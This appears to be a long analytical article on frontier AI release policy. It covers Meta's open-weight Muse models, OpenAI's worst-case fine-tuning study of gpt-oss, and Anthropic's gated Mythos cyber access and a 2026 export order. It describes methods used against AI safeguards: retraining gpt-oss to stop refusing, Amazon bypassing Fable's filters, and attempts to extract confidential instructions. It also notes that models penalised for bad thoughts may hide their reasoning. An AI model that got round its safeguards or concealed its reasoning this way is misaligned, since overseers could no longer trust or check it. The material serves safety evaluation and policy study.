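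The framework may not have required any of this for Glimmer. It covers models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and models likely to be more capable in a dangerous field than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones. It also covers models that match one Meta has already found dangerous. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, Glimmer would reach 10²⁶ only after about 560 trillion tokens, 14 times as many as Meta used for Scout. A small student model is also unlikely to surpass its teacher. Meta seems to have applied the rules as a precaution, which makes sense because it cannot recall the weights after releasing them.

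### Zuckerberg's argument in August 2026

On the day of Glimmer's release, Zuckerberg set out his position in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that people disagree too much about values for any single superintelligence to be good for everyone, however well its makers align it. He thinks safety has to come from a balance of power, in which many people have capable AI systems that check one another. For example, he argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. He applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity, where he expects widely available models to help defenders find and fix flaws.

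The reasoning works best where both sides use the same ability against each other. It is weaker for biological weapons, because a defender with an equally good model still has to develop, test and distribute a treatment after an attack. Zuckerberg admits there are few precedents. He proposes controlling dangerous materials more than knowledge, speeding up approval of new medicines, and adjusting the strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". Such an adjustment would come too late for weights Meta had already released.

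Zuckerberg's argument also supports wide access more directly than it supports open weights. He says it is most dangerous for a lab to train a powerful model and keep it for itself. Meta can avoid that by offering a closed model to billions of people through its apps. But Meta would still decide what the model refuses and who loses access, and app users would lack the check on Meta that people who hold the weights have.

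Zuckerberg's main offer to the US government is early access. Leading labs would hand over unfinished versions of their models during training, along with engineers, so that officials could repair critical systems before the public release. In exchange he wants to avoid a fixed review period, because he believes that even a month's delay could cost the US its lead. He also asks the government to:

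- make it easier to build power plants and data centres, and keep export controls on chips
- ease the restrictions on training data that he says hold American labs back
- protect distillation, on the principle that people may learn from anything they can observe
- leave foreign open models available, and help American ones compete with them

The last request matches Meta's public stance in the dispute over open weights, in which it signed an industry letter. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) observed that the request on distillation sets Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have lobbied for help against large-scale distillation of their models. That request also serves Meta's interests, because a developer that is behind has more to gain from learning from others' outputs, and Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful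 AI model* placed Muse Spark behind the leading models of both companies.

Zuckerberg writes that neither he nor anyone else should alone decide how superintelligence is deployed. Under the April framework, Meta's chief AI officer, Wang, and its director of alignment and risk assign the risk ratings, and Wang must approve deployment. Wang therefore runs the lab that builds the models and also judges whether they are safe to release. Zuckerberg announced that Meta was giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria and to review whether each release meets them. This would be a real improvement, but a limited one, because Zuckerberg acknowledges that Meta is a founder-controlled company, and a founder who controls the shareholder vote can replace directors who oppose him.

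### Muse Spark Open

Since Glimmer, Meta has released the weights of a much larger model. In August it promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks", Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported, and it did so on 15 October. The model has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active for any token, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Two Apple Mac Studio desktops with a terabyte of memory between them can run it.

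By then Muse Spark 1.2 was no longer Meta's best model. Meta had released version 1.3 in early September and would not say whether it would publish the model's weights, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. The company had also launched a more advanced closed model, Muse Wonder.

| 2026 | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Closed |
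| 9 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed |
| Early August | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed for about ten weeks |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Open, under Apache 2.0 |
| Early September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed at launch |
| By October | Muse Wonder | Closed |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open, built from version 1.2 | Open, under Meta's own licence |

Meta gave the open version extra safety training, since people would run it without the protections of Meta's own services. Meta reported that the model met the release thresholds of its framework, which it now calls the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. It published detailed results in the model card but had not yet released the full evaluation report.

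Muse Spark Open's licence is stricter than Glimmer's. It bans military and critical infrastructure uses and requires a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label (Riley, 2026, *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*). Developers can put the model in their own software for free, but a company that sells it as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue has passed $20 million over 12 months.

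*Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) connects the release to the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models. Glimmer could plausibly qualify, but Muse Spark Open probably can't, because its licence restricts use and, with 42 billion active weights, it would pass the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations after training on about 40 trillion tokens, as many as Meta used for Scout a year and a half earlier.

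### Safety or revenue

Meta has repeatedly cited safety, in general terms, as a reason for withholding weights. Zuckerberg did so in 2025, and Axios's sources did in April 2026. According to Kitson, citing Bloomberg, Wang said in October that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons. None of these statements identifies a dangerous ability that made Muse Spark's weights unsafe to publish.

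Meta also released the weights of a later version of the same model six months after the closed launch. The risk may have fallen by then, because Meta had time for more tests and safety training. Chinese developers had also published open models that beat Muse Spark Open at coding in Meta's own comparison, which reduces the marginal risk of releasing it. But users can undo the safety training, and Meta did not make the marginal-risk argument when it announced the release.

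The commercial explanation has more specific evidence. In 2024 Zuckerberg could say that open releases cost Meta little because it did not sell access to its models. By August 2026 Meta was selling access by the token, and Jewish World Review reported that the company had begun to prioritise proprietary models it could charge for. The hosting clause in Muse Spark Open's licence protects that income from large competitors. Zuckerberg wrote in August that labs copy one another's innovations within months and that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". Meta kept Muse Spark 1.2 closed for slightly more than two months.

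Both motives may be real, and they often lead to the same decision, since the newest model is usually both the most valuable and the least understood. Outsiders could tell them apart if Meta opened its best model after it passed the tests, or kept an old one closed because it failed, but Meta has done neither so far. According to Kitson, Meta has published no performance data for Muse Wonder, so outsiders have little basis for judging whether it would pass the tests for an open release.

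## OpenAI's gpt-oss: testing the worst case before release

On 5 August 2025, four months after Llama 4, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, OpenAI tried to make the larger model as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity, and it published a study of the results. Meta had reported no such test for Llama 4, though it has since added one to its release framework.

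OpenAI had announced its plan that spring. Willison (2025) quotes Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, as saying that start-ups and developers wanted models they could fine-tune, run on their own premises and use without giving up control of their data. OpenAI then delayed the launch several times for more safety testing and refinement, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's first new open-weight LLMs in six years are here*. OpenAI also had a political reason for the release. *Open weights and AI for all* (OpenAI, 2025) ties the models to a programme that helps allied countries build AI infrastructure.

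Both are mixture-of-experts models that handle only text. The larger has 117 billion weights, with 5.1 billion active for each token, and the smaller has 21 billion. OpenAI stored most of the weights at just over four bits each, so the larger model takes up about 65 gigabytes and fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU, while the smaller runs in 16 gigabytes of memory. The licence is Apache 2.0, with a separate usage policy. OpenAI kept the training data, the training code and its stronger models closed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the release "the result of billions of dollars of research" (Fortune, 2025).

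OpenAI published larger and larger versions of GPT-2 over nine months and watched what people did with each. It released gpt-oss all at once, so it had to finish testing before anyone outside the company could download the weights.

### The line the model had to stay below

OpenAI uses a policy called the Preparedness Framework to decide which models are too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. The framework tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. The relevant threshold for gpt-oss is called High. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats.

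OpenAI had already treated the closed ChatGPT agent as High in biology when it launched in July 2025. It could not protect gpt-oss with filters and account bans in the same way, so in effect the model had to stay below High even after an attacker retrained it.

The ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b was below High in all three categories, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI then asked two further questions:

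1. Could someone fine-tune the model to reach High in biology or cybersecurity?
2. Would releasing it significantly advance what open models can do in biology?

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the experiments behind the answers in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They point out that earlier developers mostly reported how often the released version of a model refused unsafe requests, although a determined attacker would use a modified version.

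OpenAI's team imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure and at least a million dollars for computing, who could collect specialised data but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They played this attacker using OpenAI's own training system, which is probably better than most real attackers could get. They left out self-improvement because the model was far from the High threshold in that area and they doubted that fine-tuning would change that.

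### Biology

The team first produced a version of gpt-oss-120b that almost never refused and was otherwise about as capable as before. They then trained it to research biology questions with a web browser and to answer questions about laboratory work. They added material on finding mistakes in lab protocols because early versions fell furthest short of human experts at that task.

The team's main comparison was with OpenAI's closed model o3, using a version without refusals to approximate what someone might get out of a closed model by tricking it. They also tested three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

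| Test | What it measures | Expert score | Worst-case gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Knowledge of the five stages of creating a biological threat | 20% | Above the experts, level with the open models |
| Tacit knowledge | Know-how that specialists rarely write down | 80% for the experts' consensus answers | Below the consensus, within about a point of o3 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published lab protocols | 54% | Below the experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek |
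| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3, above the open models |

The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on the long-form questions because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the experts. A developer that tested only the released version would have missed what the model could do after retraining.

Wallace and colleagues scored the retrained model one point above o3 on tacit knowledge, while the model card, which is based on a slightly later version of gpt-oss, shows o3 ahead. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped OpenAI run four more tests. On average, the worst-case model did about as well as o3 on these tests and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

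OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High. That conclusion relies heavily on a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below the threshold. But METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, described o3 as close to High, since it had beaten the experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests whether models can find errors in lab protocols. The case for releasing gpt-oss therefore depended to an unusual degree on how poorly models did on this test.

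OpenAI had also tried to make the weights themselves safer by filtering hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halving the amount taken from several biology datasets. To test whether this had worked, it compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. When refusals were not a factor, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. Casper and colleagues consider this a failure of filtering, but note that other teams have sharply reduced what models know about dangerous biology. The contrast suggests that results depend on how the filtering is done.

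Wallace and colleagues found the result somewhat reassuring, because if removing the data did little harm to the model, an attacker might gain little by putting it back. They didn't test putting it back, though, and they list this among the ways they may have underestimated the worst case. gpt-oss stayed below High because its ability was limited, since neither its refusals nor its filtered data would have stopped the attacker they imagined.

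### Cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver has to exploit a planted flaw to find hidden text. They kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test. They also ran the model on five simulated networks, where an attacker must chain several steps to reach a goal.

The training barely helped. On the professional puzzles, the retrained model's gain over ordinary gpt-oss was within the margin of error, and it scored 3 percentage points below o3. On the simulated networks, every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints. OpenAI had no human scores for comparison, but it expected a security professional to solve all the networks and most of the puzzles.

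In biology, most of the improvement had come from ending refusals and from web browsing. In cybersecurity, gpt-oss had never refused the test questions, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. The model failed mostly because it misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early.

This makes the cyber result less reassuring for later models than for gpt-oss. If gpt-oss was limited at hacking mainly by its general competence, a more capable model would be better at hacking even without specific training.

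An attacker can also try repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. They thought this might be practical for a well-funded group privately searching open-source code for flaws, but much less so for an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. Their training data contained no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws, and they used fairly simple tools, so a better-equipped attacker might get further.

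### What the outside reviewers asked for

OpenAI invited METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. The reviewers saw an early draft of the study, details of the training data, and results from a trial run on o4-mini. They also had an hour to question the authors.

According to METR, OpenAI limited it to recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the testing, and could be carried out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed and approved its account before publication. METR removed one reference at OpenAI's request because it concerned a confidential draft, but says its conclusions did not change.

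The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked as urgent. Some of these changed the evidence substantially. An early version of ProtocolQA had overestimated how well models did, so OpenAI corrected it and reran every model. It added the training data on protocol errors and created TroubleshootingBench, whose questions come from protocols that have never been online. It also stated its assumptions about the attacker and reported how many failures were refusals and how many reflected a lack of ability.

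OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations:

- **Use a stronger test set-up everywhere.** The reviewers wanted the model to generate several options and keep the best one in all the evaluations. OpenAI had tried this in some of them and expected little from the rest.
- **Drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High,** because it only partly reflects real laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI replied that the test gave a warning signal that nothing else provided.
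- **Measure what open and closed models can do together,** with an open model filling in wherever a closed one refuses. OpenAI answered that closed models rarely refused its test questions, most of which were harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones, so the exercise would show little.

OpenAI's answer on combined use is fair as a comment on the tests, but it doesn't resolve the reviewers' question. A real attacker could use a stronger closed model for the innocent-looking parts of a project and gpt-oss only for the parts that the closed model refuses.

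METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not fully met its request for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI listed this among the recommendations it had adopted, but METR counted it as only partly addressed. OpenAI first answered that it decides through a "holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical ability, but did not reveal them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but they have to take OpenAI's word that o3 was below High.

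### How the result became a marginal-risk argument

OpenAI's second question was about marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues gave more weight to comparisons with existing models than OpenAI had in earlier releases, reasoning that a developer can do so little once the weights are out. This is a slightly odd reason, since being unable to intervene is at least as good a reason to worry about the model's absolute risk.

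OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, which the worst-case version of gpt-oss generally beat. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while OpenAI was still testing. OpenAI concluded that, with those two models available, gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art on tests relevant to biosecurity. The marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss had fallen because of other companies' releases, although gpt-oss itself was no safer.

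In its study, OpenAI describes the retrained model as generally the most capable of the open models in biology, and concludes that the release "may contribute net-new biorisk capabilities" without significantly advancing the frontier.

The comparison was uneven, though mostly in a way that helps OpenAI's case. The team retrained gpt-oss and gave it a browser, but tested the other open models without retraining and usually without a browser. Attackers could improve those models too, so the real gap was probably smaller than the measured one. OpenAI's baseline was the open models available in the summer of 2025. Zhang argues more broadly that marginal-risk comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish.

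### How small additions can sum to a large one

Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a biology test, and real danger begins at 60. Every developer follows the rule of releasing a model only if its worst-case version scores no more than 4 points above the best open model. If each release gains the full 4 points, the fifth will reach 60 without any developer breaking the rule.

A step of 4 points is realistic, since retrained gpt-oss led DeepSeek by about that much on SecureBio's tests. It could also be missed, because some of OpenAI's results had margins of error several points wide, and a developer could honestly report each step as within the noise. The total of 20 points would be obvious only to someone still comparing new models with the one that scored 40.

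Wallace and colleagues themselves warn of this gradual climb and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. OpenAI did not base its decision on marginal risk alone, because it also had a fixed limit, the High threshold. But that limit is a weak defence against a gradual climb, because outsiders can't see it and would not know if OpenAI moved it.

Another reply is that a developer acting alone can't prevent the climb. If OpenAI had withheld gpt-oss, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking would still have been available, and someone else would soon have taken the next step. This is a good argument about any single release, but every developer can make it, so it is a poor argument about all the releases together. This suggests that developers need a shared limit. Tse and colleagues note that a United Nations panel has called for common thresholds, but that nobody has yet set any specifically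 for open-weight models.

The danger line may also move. If companies that make DNA to order screened their customers better, the line in the example might rise from 60 to 70, and five releases would leave the models below it. For this to work, defences have to improve at least as fast as the models, and developers control only how fast the models improve.

Test scores are also an imperfect measure of harm. Ten extra points may add no danger if an attacker's main difficulty is obtaining materials or working with them by hand. In that case, the risk could stay flat for several releases and then jump when a model removes the last serious obstacle, though a marginal test might show only another 4-point gain.

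Tse and colleagues argue that developers should set more cautious warning levels for open weights than for closed models, because a closed model's safeguards reduce some of the risk. OpenAI used the same High threshold for both. A lower threshold for open weights would have made the decision to release a model roughly level with o3 in biology much harder.

I find the marginal argument convincing for gpt-oss, given what people could already download, but it offers little support for later releases. By September 2026, open models were only about four months behind closed ones, according to Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026), so a developer making the same comparison would be measuring against far more capable models. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued, and that developers would then need new approaches, such as safeguards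 that survive fine-tuning.

### Hosting partners and safety tools

People could get the models on launch day through Hugging Face, Databricks, Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's AWS, according to Heath, in *OpenAI releases a free GPT model that can run on your laptop*. OpenAI doesn't offer gpt-oss in ChatGPT or through its API. According to its help page, OpenAI receives no data from copies that people run themselves unless they choose to share it. Anyone who sees the models being misused can report it through a form.

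This leaves most of the protection to whoever deploys the model. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to put a deployer's instructions above a user's, so that a company could set rules its customers could not override. The training worked less well than in OpenAI's closed models. When testers tried to make gpt-oss-120b reveal its confidential instructions, it resisted 83% of the time, compared with 99% for o4-mini. The two models were about equally good at resisting known tricks for getting past refusals.

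OpenAI also put no direct training pressure on the written reasoning of either gpt-oss model, because it had found that penalising a model for bad thoughts can teach it to hide them while it goes on misbehaving. Developers can monitor the models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but OpenAI warns them not to show it to users unfiltered, since it may contain material that breaks OpenAI's rules.

In October, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two more specialised open-weight models for checking content. A company writes its own policy in ordinary language and gives it to the model along with a message or post. The model classifies the content as breaking the policy or not, and can explain its reasoning. The company can change its rules by editing the text, without training a new filter. OpenAI shares advice on using these models through a community run with ROOST, a group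 that works on open safety tools.

People have downloaded the safeguard models much less than gpt-oss itself. In April 2026, OpenAI's Hugging Face page listed 7.35 million downloads for gpt-oss-20b, 4.34 million for gpt-oss-120b, and about 93,000 for the two safeguard models combined. Most people who downloaded gpt-oss evidently did not download a safeguard model, but these counts don't measure how many users are protected, because one company can protect many users with a single download.

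### What OpenAI has opened since

OpenAI's later open releases have been small or specialised. Besides the safeguard models, its Hugging Face page lists circuit-sparsity, a text model with 400 million weights. In 2026 it released Privacy Filter under the Apache 2.0 licence. The model finds personal information in text so that people can remove it on their own machines (LLM Reference, *OpenAI Privacy Filter Models by OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI's help page on its open-weight models still covered only gpt-oss and gpt-oss-safeguard in August 2026, and the releases listed on its research page between 9 July and 4 November include no open-weight model.

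None of these gave OpenAI much reason to repeat the worst-case test. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) presents performance results and baseline evaluations, which seems proportionate for versions of gpt-oss that OpenAI had retrained to classify content. A general-purpose open model clearly stronger than o3 would be a harder test of the method, but OpenAI has not yet released one.

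## Claude Mythos Preview: access for selected partners only

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not sell to the public even as a closed service. OpenAI had published gpt-oss after concluding that attackers could not retrain it to a dangerous level, but Mythos Preview could already, without retraining, find unknown flaws in widely used software and build working attacks on them by itself. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, hoping that they would repair their software before other developers had equally capable models.

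### What the model could do

In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of 7 April, the company reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them, and wrote many of the exploits (programs that use a flaw to attack), without human steering. Anthropic gave three examples that the software's maintainers had already patched:

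- OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine by connecting to it.
- FFmpeg, which countless programs use to encode and decode video, had a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had hit five million times.
- In the Linux kernel, the model chained several flaws together so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine.

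For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the details. The hash doesn't reveal those details, but Anthropic can use it later to prove what it knew in April.

Anthropic attributes these abilities to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning, which fits what OpenAI's hacking tests of gpt-oss had suggested.

### Who got in, and on what terms

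Anthropic called the access scheme Project Glasswing. Its eleven outside launch partners were three cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), four hardware makers (Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA), two security firms (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could scan their own code and open-source code.

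The selection criteria became clearer on 2 June, when Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries. Anthropic said that a successful attack on the code of any of these members could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also joined, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

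Members used the model through Anthropic's API or through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry, which are run by three of the launch partners. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Members agreed to share their findings with one another as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

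### What the partners found

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May, again under the title *Project Glasswing* (2026). About 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of that severity, and judged the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, a model anyone could pay to use.

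Anthropic does not explain how its partners rated severity, but its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects gives some idea of how reliable their total is. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 flaws in those projects as high or critical. Human reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 91% as real flaws, but only 62% as high or critical. If the partners relied on the model's ratings, and it overrated severity at the same rate, about 6,200 of their 10,000 flaws would be high or critical.

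Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 by its count. Many reports were recent, and Anthropic may have missed some patches that maintainers made quietly. But serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up.

Companies fixing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. By then, it was harder to find people with time to check and repair code than to get access to a model that could find flaws.

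### One model under two names

Anthropic wrote on 22 May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model, and on 2 June that it had still not developed them. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic later said that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and private testers had helped it attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in the weeks before the launch. That testing must have overlapped with the two earlier statements, which makes the change of position look abrupt.

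Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, use the same underlying model. When a Fable user makes a risky request about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, the system passes it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions on average and acknowledged that some harmless requests would also be redirected. Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards for Mythos 5, which went first to Glasswing members.

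The arrangement depends on Anthropic keeping the weights private, because Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards and publishing the weights would remove that difference.

### The June 2026 export order

On 12 June, three days after Fable's launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) adds that the order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to ensure compliance, presumably because it could not check each user's nationality.

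The government's concern came from a report by Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners. Amazon's researchers said they had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify exploitable flaws, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). Anthropic replied that the method amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. It said the examples it had seen were minor and already known, and that public models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them too. Defenders make the same request every day, so it is hard for a filter to tell them from attackers.

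On 26 June the government let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again. Sobhan describes them as a small group of American cybersecurity firms. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In a letter quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, the government said that exporting the models no longer required a licence.

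In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions. Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time.

The order worked because Anthropic and its partners controlled the servers that held the weights. But it also cut off defenders, including the US National Security Agency, which had been using Mythos. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI. The control that lets a developer stop an attacker also gives a hospital in Germany reason to worry about relying on a closed model.

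The order affected other companies' plans too. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited its GPT-5.6 models to selected partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected that the process wasn't "optimal".

### Applying for Mythos today

By December 2026, the general version was Fable 5.2 and the restricted version was Mythos 5.2. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of Mythos Preview's price. The safeguards seem to make Fable only slightly less useful outside the sensitive fields. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks.

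In October Anthropic replaced selection by invitation with applications, which security teams make through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Biologists apply through a separate programme. The cyber programme has three tiers:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
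| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, building exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

An individual applies for Defense Access with a government photo ID. A small firm that wants Red Team Access may have to show a year of business registration, two certified testers and a recent report or client reference. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access with the US government. At every tier, Anthropic bans a range of uses, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. It also keeps users' data by default to monitor for misuse.

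Applicants for Specialized Access must explain what they can't do in the tier below, and Anthropic warns that running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify. But Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members straight into this tier, and its announcement mentions no new application. Members it had picked for the importance of their code therefore kept an advantage that similar organisations must now justify.

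### OpenAI's registration scheme

OpenAI took a different approach with Trusted Access for Cyber, which it had introduced in February 2026. A week after Glasswing's launch, it announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. About 40 organisations were getting Mythos Preview at that point, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to rely on identity checks and objective criteria, and to automate them over time.

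OpenAI also chose who got its highest level of access. It initially limited GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. By June, according to its help page, OpenAI was weighing each applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", a largely subjective criterion. It also barred customers from reselling their access.

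In August OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two tiers, which OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around OpenAI's general models. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI has trained for security work. OpenAI measured how often each would carry out requests for advanced attack work, such as building chains of exploits:

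- GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, with its filters: 1.5%
- GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue: 2.0%
- GPT-5.5-Cyber, the previous specialised model: 57.3%
- GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red: 95.0%

Removing the filters barely changed the result, because the general model had also learned to refuse such requests. But it had the skill to carry them out. On ExploitBench, which requires a model to turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into a full exploit, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber under the standard limits. Red tier customers are therefore paying at least partly for a model that doesn't refuse these requests.

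OpenAI has kept this division for its newer models. In September, it planned a broad release of GPT-6 Astra but reserved the model's strongest cyber abilities for a small group of testers, according to Fried (2026) in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*. In November, it launched GPT-6 Cyber, which is built on Astra, as Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*. In *GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI invites security teams to apply through Daybreak and says it trained the model to stay within the limits that researchers set.

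The two companies' schemes have become much more alike. Anthropic now accepts individuals, and OpenAI requires individual users to have hardware security keys. The main difference is that Anthropic adjusts the safeguards around one model, while OpenAI trains a separate model for its top tier.

### How long the head start lasts

Gated access gives defenders a head start only until someone publishes a comparable model without effective safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 how long that takes. AISI tested two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.AI and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for the closed models that had performed about as well.

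AISI used 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a compiled program does. The easiest 18 are suitable for a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest 8 call for more than ten years of it. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

AISI also tested models on simulated networks, where a model must carry out a whole attack. The attack it describes in detail takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model generally had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

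| Test | Open model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Simulated network | DeepSeek V4-Pro | None (it fell short of Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |

AISI's headline figure is a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek's result on the simulated network falls outside that range, so the figure describes the best open model better than it describes open models in general.

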